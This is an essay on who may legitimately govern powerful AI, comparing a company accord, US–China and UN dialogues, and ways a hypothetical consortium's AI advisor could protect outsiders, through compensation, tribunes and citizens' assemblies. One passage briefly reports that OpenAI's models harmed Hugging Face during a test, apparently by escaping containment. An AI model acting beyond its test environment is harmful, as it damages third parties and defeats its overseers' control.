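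In their article on tech companies, Erman and Furendal explain that under the democratic ideal, the people AI affects would together identify and decide on the goals of AI governance. By that standard, a debate over whether the accord's controls will prevent accidents starts too late, because somebody has already decided that preventing accidents is the goal.

They distinguish three kinds of authority that private bodies can have. A company such as OpenAI has epistemic authority, because others trust its judgement of what counts as knowledge about AI, and market authority, because its economic weight influences political decisions. Campaign groups and charities may have moral authority, which comes from pursuing aims that people generally think good. None of these makes a body a "democratic agent", their term for one that decides on laws and policies on behalf of others. For that, it would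 need a place in a chain of legitimacy like the EU's. A company in a regulatory process represents only itself. Even if it faithfully passed on citizens' worries, it would not be a democratic agent, because nobody gave it that job.

States could give a company the mandate it lacks, as they did in the Geneva Conventions when they gave the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor how governments apply humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal answer that states typically delegate to civil society bodies with moral authority, and they think the prospects for companies are bleak. Part of their case is therefore a prediction about what states will do. Trump's signature on the accord doesn't supply the mandate, because the accord only records what the companies will do themselves, and an American president could delegate power only on behalf of Americans.

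Erman and Furendal accept that companies can be "agents of democracy" that strengthen values such as accountability and transparency, as long as they aren't just trying to win customers' trust. The accord could help strengthen these values if the outside auditors published their findings. That would make it easier for a parliament to write good laws, but it wouldn't give the companies any more right to decide for other people.

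Himmelreich's doubt that AI companies need this kind of legitimation seems reasonable for most software. It is less convincing for a tool that its maker thinks can break into many of the world's well-protected systems. If the maker approves one hospital's security team and refuses another's, that decision may determine which hospital can defend itself.

### The US–China dialogue

Governments have a better claim than companies to act for others, but only for their own citizens. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Washington called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing called them the AI Dialogue, according to government statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that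 he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports a pledge of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. These are promises between two governments, and no court can enforce them.

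The warning channel affects everyone a serious incident could reach. If an American company's AI agents broke into computers in Australia, the agreement would give Australia no right to a warning. Even if the American and Chinese governments ran the channel perfectly, they would still decide what counts as an incident. The authorisation is also weak by Erman and Furendal's standard, because only one of the two governments was elected, by Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population.

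### The UN dialogue and its scientific panel

By a resolution of August 2025, the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote, created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others to discuss it. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue to open in Geneva in July 2026. G and N would each have had the same formal vote on the resolution as A. But neither the panel nor the Dialogue can order a company to do anything or decide who uses Astra.

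Under Koenig-Archibugi's test, the fewer policies a body can effectively choose, the fewer people have a claim to a say in it. The actual arrangement is nearly the reverse, since the UN forum includes far more states than its powers require and OpenAI includes far fewer people than its powers require. The forum matters most for how the issue is framed, which Koenig-Archibugi thinks affects virtually everyone. If enough states there treated access as a question of fairness, the companies and the two largest AI powers would find it harder to treat it only as a question of security. This influence has limits, because Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

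| Decision | Who decided | Whom it affected | Who was bound | Who paid | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on Astra | OpenAI | Anyone whose software has flaws | Approved users, by OpenAI's terms | OpenAI's investors and customers | Apply, or use another model |
| White House accord | Six companies and the US president | Anyone a frontier model could harm | Nobody by law | Presumably each company, for its own controls | Press for a law |
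| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Anyone a serious incident could reach | The two governments, by promise only | The two governments | Ask one of them to pass on warnings |
| UN dialogue and panel | The General Assembly | Few people directly | Nobody | UN members, with no extra votes for paying more | Vote as states, or speak |

### How far the advisor differs

A refusal by the consortium would be much more serious than a refusal by OpenAI in 2026. Hugging Face could turn to another model when Anthropic's refused to help, but L could not after ten years with an advisor that has no rival.

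Unlike the advisor, which only answers questions, Astra also takes actions. OpenAI's models harmed Hugging Face during a test, and better containment might have prevented it. The advisor would affect outsiders mainly through the people who read its answers, so access rules would matter more for it than they do for Astra.

OpenAI's limit is easier to defend than the consortium's rule on harvest forecasts. The limit keeps a hacking tool away from attackers, which protects people in every country, including those whose applications OpenAI turns down, whereas withholding the forecasts from G protects only the members' head start.

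Erman and Furendal's objection to companies would be weaker against a consortium of democracies, because the consortium's legitimacy can be traced to its members' own citizens, though not to anyone in L, G or N.

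## Protecting outsiders who have no vote

If the ten members keep every vote for themselves, they could still protect outsiders in other ways. Goodin looked for such ways because he accepted that a worldwide vote was impractical. According to notes on his 2007 article at the blog Knowledge Should Be Free (2021), he considered letting an electorate decide only matters in which its own people have a direct interest, and using a globally agreed body of law to compensate people whose interests it affects.

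Limiting the body's power goes a long way toward the all-affected principle. It recognizes the claim people have against a body that can affect them, and meets that claim by reducing what the body can do to them. Compensation doesn't go as far, because it counts G's losses but lets the members keep causing them as long as they pay. Goodin himself describes the basic rule in international law and public economics as "something less" than power over the decision.

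Having to compensate outsiders can still change what the members do. In the invented figures for the grain decision, treated here as money, the members gain 1,500 million by reading forecasts first, and G loses 2,000 million if its stake is 20 per head. If the members had to cover G's whole loss, reading first would leave them 500 million worse off, so they would publish. If G's stake were only 5 per head, they would read first, pay G 500 million, and keep 1,000 million, leaving G no worse off. Compensation therefore leads to the same decisions as votes weighted by stake, and in the second case it treats G better, because a weighted vote would have left G with its loss. All this assumes that the members always pay G in full.

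### Questions the advisor refuses

The most obvious limit is for the advisor to refuse any question whose purpose is to harm outsiders. This would stop a member from asking how to ruin G's wheat. It wouldn't stop the grain purchase, because the member's agency asked about the harvest to feed its own people. The limit would protect N only slightly better. The advisor would refuse to tell a member's engineers how to cut off N's water, but they could ask how much a dam at a certain bend in the river would hold and use the answer to cut off the water anyway.

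The consortium could consider effects instead of purposes and count a food shortage in G among the harms that make the advisor withhold an answer. But withholding the forecast from everyone would leave G's own importers less prepared for a real shortage. Publishing it to everyone at the same time would still warn them without giving anyone a head start.

G could partly check whether the members obeyed a publication rule. Suppose a good trader without the forecast guesses the direction of the grain price correctly 60% of the time. Such a trader would be right ten years in a row only 0.6% of the time, so a member's agency that guessed right before each publication for ten years would look suspicious. But with ten members, there is about a 6% chance that at least one would do this by luck, and G would have to wait ten harvests for the evidence.

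### Reasons and a comment period

International bodies already face some pressure to explain themselves. *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart, 2005) defines global administrative law as the practices that make such bodies accountable, in particular by holding them to adequate standards of transparency, participation, reasoned decision-making and legality, and by providing effective review of their rules and decisions. Kingsbury (2020) repeats the definition in *Frontiers of Global Administrative Law in the 2020s*. Esty (2006), in the *Yale Law Journal*, lists tools for accountability, including published drafts open to comment, a clearly identified decision-maker, and rules on conflicts of interest.

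Suppose the consortium wants its members to read harvest forecasts 30 days before anyone else. Under a comment rule, it would have to publish the draft with its reasons, wait perhaps 60 days, and answer the objections it received. G's trade ministry could send an estimate of what the 30-day delay would cost. The members could still adopt the rule, because they must answer G's objections but need not agree with them. But they would have to publish a reason, and it would be awkward to admit that they wanted to buy before others could.

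A rule on conflicts of interest might help G more. If delegates had to stand aside whenever their governments traded in the goods concerned, few of the ten could vote on harvest forecasts, since most governments buy or sell grain. The members would probably reject the rule for that reason, but such widespread conflicts also suggest that someone else should be deciding. Goodin notes that a minority in a legislature can sometimes force a recorded vote. This milder protection would still let A win with its 52%, but everybody would know how each government had voted.

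*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) gives reasons to expect little from comments alone. Companies that consult the public about AI often ask about a narrow part of a system and keep the right to judge which recommendations are feasible. Cohen and Suzor argue that outsiders also need the capacity to organise, a separation of powers inside the body they are challenging, and information from outside that body. G has a government to organise it but lacks the other two, because the consortium members who write the rules also profit from them and hold the records. N could comment on a general rule about shared rivers, but not on a question an engineer asked the advisor yesterday about N's river.

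### A guaranteed right to ask

The consortium could let every outsider consult the advisor on the same terms as the members, and the advisor would refuse the same requests from both. If the members ask 1,000 questions a day and the consortium adds 100 for outsiders, divided among them by population, G would get about one and a half questions a day. That is enough to ask about the harvest every morning, so G's buyers would learn of a shortage on the same day as other buyers.

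Nobody in N has heard of the secret fever cure, so nobody there could raise it at a hearing, but with the right to ask the advisor questions, any doctor in N would think of asking how to cure the fever. If the advisor answered, N would have the cure. If it refused, N would learn that the consortium was hiding something about fevers, and could protest. To keep N ignorant, the staff would have to make the advisor give a false answer.

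Outsiders can check whether this right is being honored more easily than they can check most promises, because they could compare the forecasts they receive with what happens. But they couldn't see whether members got fuller answers to the same questions unless a friendly member showed them. The right could also make G as dependent on the consortium as L is, which is more dangerous if the members can withdraw the right.

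### G's claim for compensation

Suppose G buys 10 million tonnes of grain every April. In early March grain costs $250 a tonne. A member's agency then buys heavily, and G pays $300. G's loss from the head start is less than the full $500 million difference, because the harvest was going to fail and the price would have risen once other buyers found out. If everybody had read the forecast at the same time, G might have paid $285. The head start then cost G $15 a tonne, or $150 million.

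G must first show that the advisor gave an answer. The consortium keeps its question records secret, so G knows only that the agency bought early. The agency can say that its own agronomists had inspected the fields.

Even if a leak proves that the forecast existed, G must show that the forecast caused the purchase. Perhaps the agency usually buys 3 million tonnes of grain every March and bought 5 million this year. An official may say that the government had already decided to enlarge its reserves, and the documents that would settle the question belong to the member.

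Economists will disagree about whether G would otherwise have paid $285 or $295, a difference worth $100 million. The advisor could probably make the best estimate, but the other side controls the advisor.

If a tribunal had a 50% chance of accepting each of the three points, given that it accepted the ones before, G would win one claim in eight. In the units used earlier, the members would expect to pay 250 million for a head start worth 1,500 million to them, so they would carry on. They would stop only if G won more than 75% of its claims, which requires about a 91% chance on each point.

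Shifting the burden of proof would help. The tribunal could presume that a member that bought unusually early had used the forecast, unless the consortium opened its records. Alternatively, an automatic fund could, without a tribunal, pay importers a fixed sum per tonne whenever the price rose more than 10% in the month before a forecast became public, whatever the cause. The fund would sometimes pay out for price rises caused by a drought rumour, and the sum would never match G's loss exactly, but G could collect it using only published prices and import figures. Goodin's 2024 chapter, *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, makes a general case for such arrangements, because standing rules are more efficient than a fresh negotiation each time when people deal with one another often.

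N could not use either method to claim for the fever cure, because no price changed and nobody in N knew there was anything to claim for. Even if the records were open, N would have to establish a baseline on which keeping a cure secret counts as a loss.

### How the World Bank hears complaints

The World Bank lends for projects such as roads and dams, which sometimes harm people who live nearby. In 1994 it created the Inspection Panel, a three-member body that investigates complaints that the bank harmed a community by breaking its own policies. IPS's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026), by the law professors Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter, describes it as the first independent body of its kind at any international organisation. Both men helped set it up, so they are not neutral about its value.

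A community sends a request, and the Panel checks whether it is eligible. According to the Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025), an investigation and follow-up may come next. The bank's Board of Executive Directors decides whether to accept the Panel's advice. In April 2026, for example, the Panel announced that the Board had agreed to an investigation of a cyclone recovery project in Mozambique and agreed not to investigate an emissions project in Indonesia.

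By May 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints, or about six a year, and 52 of them came from Africa. Only some complaints lead to an investigation. The Inspection Panel's *Agility and Resilience During Change* reports eight new requests in the 2025 financial year, six of which the Panel registered. That year the Panel finished investigating a Tanzanian conservation project and found that restricting access to protected areas can harm the safety and livelihoods of people who live nearby.

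When a complaint succeeds, the bank's management writes a plan to address the Panel's findings. The Board approves the plan, and management has reported on progress twice a year since April 2016, according to the World Bank's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025). So the people whose conduct the Panel criticised write the remedy and report on their own progress. In the 2025 financial year, after a case in Togo, the Panel recommended for the first time that somebody verify a plan.

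Bradlow and Hunter call the record mixed. One success they cite is a Ugandan case about the dangers a road project posed to women and children. In India, a related complaints body found that the bank's private-sector arm had broken the rules over a coal-fired power plant, and IPS reports that the finding was ignored. The bank is now considering merging its complaints bodies. Bradlow and Hunter want to keep a panel of three, serving staggered six-year terms, partly because three people can resist pressure from management better than one.

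A similar panel could solve part of G's problem, because panelists could read the advisor's records without publishing them. But the World Bank's Panel checks only whether the bank broke its own policies. Under that standard, G would have no valid complaint if the access rules let consortium members read harvest forecasts first. N couldn't complain about a secret the way villagers can complain about a road, because N can't see it. The panel would therefore need the power to open an inquiry without waiting for a complaint.

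### Which protections work without trust

The rules differ in how much outsiders would have to take on faith:

| Rule | For G | For N | What outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse questions meant to harm outsiders | Doesn't cover the grain purchase | Stops only openly hostile questions | Staff judge purposes honestly |
| Publish forecasts to everyone at once | Removes the head start | No help with the cure or the river | No member reads them early |
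| Give reasons and take comments | A hearing on the forecast rule | A hearing on general rules | The printed reasons are the real ones |
| Guarantee a right to ask | The forecast on the same day | Could reveal the cure | Members don't get better answers |
| Compensate proven losses | Rarely pays while records are secret | Nothing for the cure | The consortium produces its records |
| Compensate automatically | Pays roughly the right amount | Nothing for the cure | Very little, if an outside bank holds the money |
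| Set up a complaints panel | Helps if somebody broke a rule | Helps if the panel can open its own inquiries | The members act on its findings |

Automatic compensation requires the least trust because it is calculated from public figures. G can use it because grain has a price. N's possible losses leave hardly any public trace, so N depends mostly on the right to ask and on inspectors who can read the records. N therefore has to trust the consortium, or somebody inside it, the most, although it knows the least about what the consortium is doing.

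### Whether protection can replace a say

In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin writes that democracies owe affected people the vote "or equivalent protections". He was discussing future generations, who cannot vote yet. G's people lack a vote only because the members refuse them one, so his argument does not excuse that refusal.

*Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, a chapter in Fung and Gray's volume, illustrates the objection with a benevolent monarch. He may consider his subjects' interests, allow them advocates and hear their cases, but they still have no power over his decisions. A consortium that adopted every rule in the table could leave outsiders in the same position.

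Protecting the monarch's subjects well has some value. *Rights and Votes*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, observes that courts and constitutional theorists have long recognised that rights can compensate for a lack of political power. Under segregation in the American South, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had to choose between spending its resources on access to the ballot and on stronger rights. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* (2012) argues that inequality can fully explain what seems wrong about being affected without a say, without appeal to exclusion. If that is right, equal access to the forecasts might answer most of G's complaint, and a vote would matter mainly as a means to that access.

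The consortium might add that G would have agreed to these protections if anyone had asked. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in rational discussion. Lagerspetz points out that this differs from the all-affected principle, because a norm can pass the test without anyone consulting the people concerned. The test is a good standard for drafting rules, but if the members alone decide what G could accept, they will probably conclude that G could accept whatever suits them.

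Protection seems able to replace a say over individual answers. G doesn't need a vote on each question if its buyers see the forecast on the same day as everyone else and a fund pays them when something goes wrong. Protection can't replace a say over the protections themselves, because A, with 52% of the votes, could repeal the fund, close the panel and end the right to ask on its own. A two-thirds rule would force A to find partners, but none of them would answer to G. The members could secure the protections by promising not to change them without the outsiders' agreement, but that would give the outsiders a veto, which is a vote on that one subject.

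## Who can speak for outsiders

If the members promised not to change the outsiders' protections without the outsiders' consent, someone would have to give or refuse consent for 6.7 billion people. A representative whom the members appoint, pay and can dismiss will probably agree to whatever the members want. So it matters who chooses the representative, who can dismiss them, and whether a refusal would block the change.

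### Advice and binding power

*Democratic AI is Possible* sets out a "Democracy Levels" framework, which grades how much power a body that used to decide alone has handed to a democratic process. If outsiders took part in such a process on harvest forecasts, the levels would work like this:

- **Level 0:** The consortium writes the rule alone.
- **Level 1:** The consortium asks outsiders for advice when it wants to, on a question it chooses, and decides what to do with the answer.
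- **Level 2:** Outsiders write a complete rule, which takes effect unless the consortium amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance.
- **Level 3:** The outsiders' rule binds the consortium, provided it is feasible and stays within the agreed subject.
- **Level 4:** The process also starts automatically, for example whenever a member proposes to delay publication.
- **Level 5:** Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when and how such processes run.

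A comment period gets no further than Level 1, however many comments arrive.

The levels measure power, so a body can rank high without being representative. Meta, which owns Facebook, has an Oversight Board whose rulings on individual posts are binding. Those rulings are at Level 4, but Meta did not design the Board to be democratically representative. Meta's Community Forums are meant to represent the public, but they are at Level 1 because they only inform its decisions. The framework therefore includes a separate assessment of a process's quality, and a warning against binding anyone to a process whose participants are badly informed or easy to manipulate.

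The case for handing over power is stronger when a decision harms or benefits other people, when they can't reasonably avoid those effects, and when the effects are large enough to justify a democratic process. The forecast rule meets all three conditions for G. L's licence fee doesn't meet the second condition at first, because L can cancel, but it does after ten years of dependence.

### Governments

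Governments already have diplomats who negotiate for their people. In July 2026, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, 163 of its 193 member states sent delegations to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. More than half of the written suggestions submitted beforehand came from Asia and Africa, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. But the UN chose not to make the Dialogue a negotiation, so that every country could take part on an equal footing. The Dialogue ended with a summary of the co-chairs' observations. A similar forum on the advisor would let G speak, but only at Level 1.

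A government may also represent its own people badly. Suppose a general has seized power in G, and his family owns large grain farms. When a member buys early and the price jumps, the general's family profits while people in the cities go hungry. He might agree to keep the forecasts private in return for a licence that helps his police find opponents. G's people didn't choose him and can't remove him, and having him speak for them would leave them worse off.

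If the consortium refused to deal with unelected governments, people who already have no say at home would lose their only official voice abroad, and members would be tempted to find fault with the elections of any government that opposed them. It seems better to let every government speak but limit what it can give away. If the right to ask the advisor questions belongs to G's people, the general can't sell it. Charities and farmers' unions could also speak for people he ignores, and *What kind of power can citizens exercise beyond the state?* describes how claims to speak for others could help citizens gain influence across borders.

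Governments are best suited to speak for outsiders when a decision binds the state itself. L's licence binds L's ministries, and if L's elections are free, its government answers to the people who live under those ministries. The all-subjected principle supports giving L's government a veto over this decision.

### A tribune for non-citizens

In *Democratic theory and global society*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson proposed a tribune for non-citizens, an official who would speak within a state for foreigners affected by its decisions. The name comes from ancient Rome, where the common people elected tribunes who could veto the acts of other officials. The consortium could appoint a tribune to speak for all outsiders, in keeping with the all-affected principle.

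If the members chose the tribune by votes weighted by payment, A could appoint a friend and dismiss anyone who caused trouble. Alternatively, the 183 outsider states in the UN could elect the tribune for a single six-year term, and only they could end it early. Unelected governments would still vote, but the general in G would have only one of the 183 votes and couldn't make private deals with the members on behalf of all the outsiders.

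A tribune, like the members of a complaints panel, could read the advisor's secret records, find N's fever cure there, and object on N's behalf.

The drawback is that one tribune has to represent outsiders who want different things. Some export grain and profit when a member's early purchase pushes up the price, so publishing the forecasts would help G but hurt them. The tribune would have to decide whose interests come first, without instructions from either group.

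*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that different groups' preferences may deserve different weights at different stages of building an AI system, and that the weights should be set democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council advised by experts. Under this approach, a council of outsiders could rank interests, and the tribune could apply the ranking to decisions the council isn't allowed to see.

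Bachmann and colleagues also show that people make contestable choices when they decide whether to build a system for a particular use, which data to collect, how to label them, and what to train the system to do. A tribune who saw only the finished access rules would miss most of these choices. They suggest that intermediaries with technical expertise, such as regulators or advocacy organisations, could represent the public, so the tribune would need engineers on staff as well as lawyers.

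### Delegates exchanged between states

States could also seat delegates in one another's institutions. A delegate from G might sit in A's parliament when it discussed grain, and A's delegate could do the same in G. France and Germany do something similar on a small scale. Under a treaty signed in 2019, a minister from one country regularly attends cabinet meetings of the other.

Each delegate answers to the government that sent them, so G's delegate would take orders from the general. Exchanged delegates normally speak without voting, and even with a vote, one delegate in a parliament of several hundred would rarely change a result. They are mainly useful because decision-makers hear their objections before acting.

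Delegate exchanges also favour states with something to offer. A member state would gain little from a seat in the parliament of a small, poor country, so it might refuse. In practice, exchanges are closer to the contribution rule than to the all-affected principle. They would also require the ten members to host 1,830 delegates in total if each member exchanged one delegate with each of the 183 outsiders.

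The arrangement works better for N's river. The upstream member and N both use the water, and each can harm the other, for example by building dams or polluting fishing grounds near the border. So each would have a reason to let the other's delegate attend its water authority's meetings. N's delegate could ask whether anyone had consulted the advisor about a dam.

### A hundred people drawn by lot

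A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen partly at random to resemble a population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. The first worldwide one, the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, met in 2021. An algorithm picked 100 points on the globe, favouring places where more people live, and local organisations recruited people near each point. The final sample roughly matched the world's population in gender, age, education and attitudes to climate change. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, reported that 60% of the members came from Asia and 17% from Africa, and that 70% lived on $10 a day or less.

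Members of the Global Assembly met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, found that members came from diverse backgrounds but expressed a fairly narrow range of views. Hardly anyone questioned whether climate change was real or challenged an economy based on growth. Many members treated the facilitators as teachers and one another as classmates. The experts' talks were recorded in advance, so members had little chance to question the experts. Unreliable internet, power cuts and dependence on English translation also made it harder for poorer members to take part.

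Similar problems could affect an assembly on the advisor, especially if its members learned about the access rules by asking the advisor itself.

The assembly produced a People's Declaration and presented it at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues (2025) report in *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* that neither the conference nor any government formally endorsed its recommendations. The organisers had not sought formal endorsement from the UN climate body because they feared that powerful institutions would take over the assembly. This kept the assembly independent, but nobody had promised to respond to it. The organisers also announced the declaration on the first day of the conference, when much of the negotiating was already over. About 70% of the members who answered a survey at the start expected the assembly to make a considerable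 difference or a lot of difference. After the conference, little more than half did.

Conway-Lamb and colleagues conclude that a future assembly needs two-way links with several institutions, strong enough to make them respond but loose enough to keep the assembly independent. The consortium could meet this standard by holding an assembly a few months before it revised the access rules, letting the members choose some of the questions, and answering each recommendation in writing. That would only be Level 1, because Level 2 requires recommendations to take effect unless the consortium vetoes them.

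### The 2026 assembly on food

A second worldwide assembly, on food and climate, met online between January and March 2026. According to Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*, its 105 members would spend 42 hours together in 14 sessions, and the lottery that chose them slightly favoured people in the countries most vulnerable to climate change. Rich Wilson, one of the organisers, reports in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026) that the assembly agreed on 22 "calls to action", each with at least 85% support. One would reserve at least three-quarters of farm subsidies for sustainable practices. Support for protecting forests while cutting back industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the discussions.

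This assembly had better links with governments than the first. Brazil, which chaired the 2025 climate conference, belongs to a coalition that endorsed the process, and the Global Citizens' Assembly's *People in the Lead* said Brazil would invite the assembly to report back at the next conference. But Wilson writes that governments decide whether to listen. The assembly stayed at Level 1 by the framework's standard.

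Wilson takes the 29-point shift as proof that ordinary people can work through hard trade-offs when they get time and evidence. But it also means that by the end, the members no longer thought like the people they were chosen to resemble. A fisherman in Indonesia who has never heard of the assembly didn't authorise the member from his region, can't remove them, and may disagree with what they now believe. This matters little while the assembly only gives advice, but much more if its decisions bind him.

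A small random assembly can also misrepresent the public by chance. If 55% of the world's people support publishing the forecasts, a random assembly of 100 will have a majority against it about 13% of the time. With 500 members, that falls to about 1%. A high threshold like the 85% reached on food makes it unlikely that the result was due to chance, but also lets a small minority block a proposal.

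### When the people most affected are missing

A random assembly of 100 people would include one person from G on average, but about 29% of the time it would include nobody from G. If N has 10 million people, it would include nobody from N about 89% of the time.

Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, raises a similar worry about forums that Meta ran with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, where thousands of people around the world discussed questions such as whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots. Young admires the scale but finds that such projects often produce abstract opinions, and that the opinions of people with little at stake may dilute the concerns of those most affected. She would begin with the people an AI system is most likely to harm.

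The 2021 assembly gives some support to this worry. Most of its members were poor, but Conway-Lamb and colleagues found little discussion of how to adapt to climate change, a major concern for millions of people in the Global South. Including affected people did not guarantee that the assembly would discuss their problems.

An assembly on harvest forecasts could reserve half its seats for people in countries that import most of their grain. G would then have more members in the assembly, and they would sit with others who face the same problem. The organisers would still have to choose which countries qualify, which would give them some power over the result, as weighted votes would.

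### Why there has been no global assembly on AI

No worldwide citizens' assembly on AI seems to have met by late 2026. Patel and Wilson (2025) argued for one in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, but the institution then being set up began with climate. Davies proposes linking local discussions around the world to the UN's talks on AI in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*. He asks the leaders of those talks to commit to "docking points" where they would hear and consider the results.

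Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) describes a March 2026 workshop of more than 50 people. Some worried that the word "citizen" excludes migrants and refugees, while others worried that forums open to all "stakeholders" mostly empower people with money and specialised knowledge.

DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, has instead argued for local and regional engagement on AI. For example, a regional assembly of 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals in November 2025, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Local assemblies are cheaper and let people speak their own language. An assembly in G could work out what G's people want from the advisor, and the general would find it harder to claim that they agreed with him. But it couldn't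 change the access rules by itself, because the consortium makes them.

### Opinions simulated by a language model

The consortium could save money by asking the advisor what people in G would say. A language model can already answer survey questions in the role of a 40-year-old farmer or a student in a particular city, and thousands of such answers look much like poll results.

In 2023 a team at Anthropic led by Esin Durmus compared a language model's answers with people's responses to international surveys. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the team asked it to answer from a particular country's perspective, its answers moved closer to opinions in that country, but sometimes repeated stereotypes.

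In 2025 Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson tested four models in studies with 3,200 people, covering 16 demographic identities. When a model played a member of a group, it tended to sound more like other people imitating that group than like its real members. Its answers also varied less than people's do. Prompting the models differently reduced these problems but didn't remove them.

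The lack of variety could change the result of the vote on grain. If G's stake is 20 per person, a weighted vote favors publishing the forecasts only if fewer than one in eight of G's people side with the members, as its grain farmers might. Suppose 15% really would, but the simulation gives nearly everyone the typical city-dweller's opinion and produces a figure of 5%. The simulated vote would then publish forecasts that a real vote would keep private.

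The advisor would probably do better than today's models, although people who have written little, such as many of G's farmers, would still be harder to predict. Researchers could check its accuracy by polling 1,000 randomly chosen people in G, which would give the true figure to within about three percentage points, but they would then hardly need the simulation for that question. Simulation is more useful for checking hundreds of draft rules quickly and finding the few that the consortium should ask real people about.

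The consortium can't ask people in N whether it should release a secret cure without telling them about it, but it can ask a simulation of them. However, only the consortium would hear the answer, and it could ignore that answer without anyone protesting. Even a perfectly accurate simulation represents nobody in the political sense, because the people it imitates can't instruct, correct or dismiss it. It provides evidence about affected interests, which is Level 1 at best.

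### A guardian for future people

Future people can't authorise or remove a guardian, so living people would have to do both. Living people can also abolish the post. Hungary's parliament elected its first commissioner for future generations in 2008, but a few years later the country merged the office into its general ombudsman's.

An assembly drawn by lot could appoint the guardian. Conway-Lamb and colleagues cite evidence that citizens' assemblies may be more likely than elections to prioritise future generations. Assembly members don't have to seek re-election, so they have less reason to favour whatever helps living voters soonest. The guardian also wouldn't owe the job to the governments whose decisions it checks.

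Almost any decision about the advisor could affect future people, so the guardian's power should be limited, perhaps to choices that are hard to reverse. If the consortium wanted to release a power station design whose waste might poison wells in 2300, the guardian could delay the release for a year and require an assembly to consider it. A permanent veto would be risky, because nobody could check whether the guardian had judged future people's interests correctly, and withholding cheap, clean power might harm them too.

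### Matching representatives to L, G and N

| Representative | Who authorises them | Who can remove them | Can they block a decision? | Principle served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Its people, if elections are free | The same people | Only if the consortium's treaty gives it a veto | All-subjected |
| Tribune | Outsider states | Outsider states | Yes, if the treaty says so | All-affected |
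| Exchanged delegate | The home government | The home government | Rarely | Partly contribution |
| Assembly by lot | Nobody directly, since a lottery chooses | Nobody, but its term is short | Only from Level 3 up | All-affected |
| Simulated opinion | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | No | None, but gives evidence of who is affected |
| Guardian for future people | Living people | Living people | Should only be able to delay | All-affected |

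L's government could represent L on the licence terms and veto changes to them. An assembly with extra seats for importers could set the policy on harvest forecasts at Level 3, and the tribune could check that the members followed it. G's government could still speak, but the general couldn't sign away the result. For the river, N could exchange delegates with its upstream neighbour.

A veto can only block changes, and the fever cure is already secret, so the tribune could veto every proposal and people in N would go on dying. Outsiders therefore also need a way to force a decision. The treaty could make every order to keep an answer secret lapse after a year unless the tribune agreed to renew it. The consortium would then have to persuade the tribune that publishing the cure was dangerous, and if it failed, N would get the cure.
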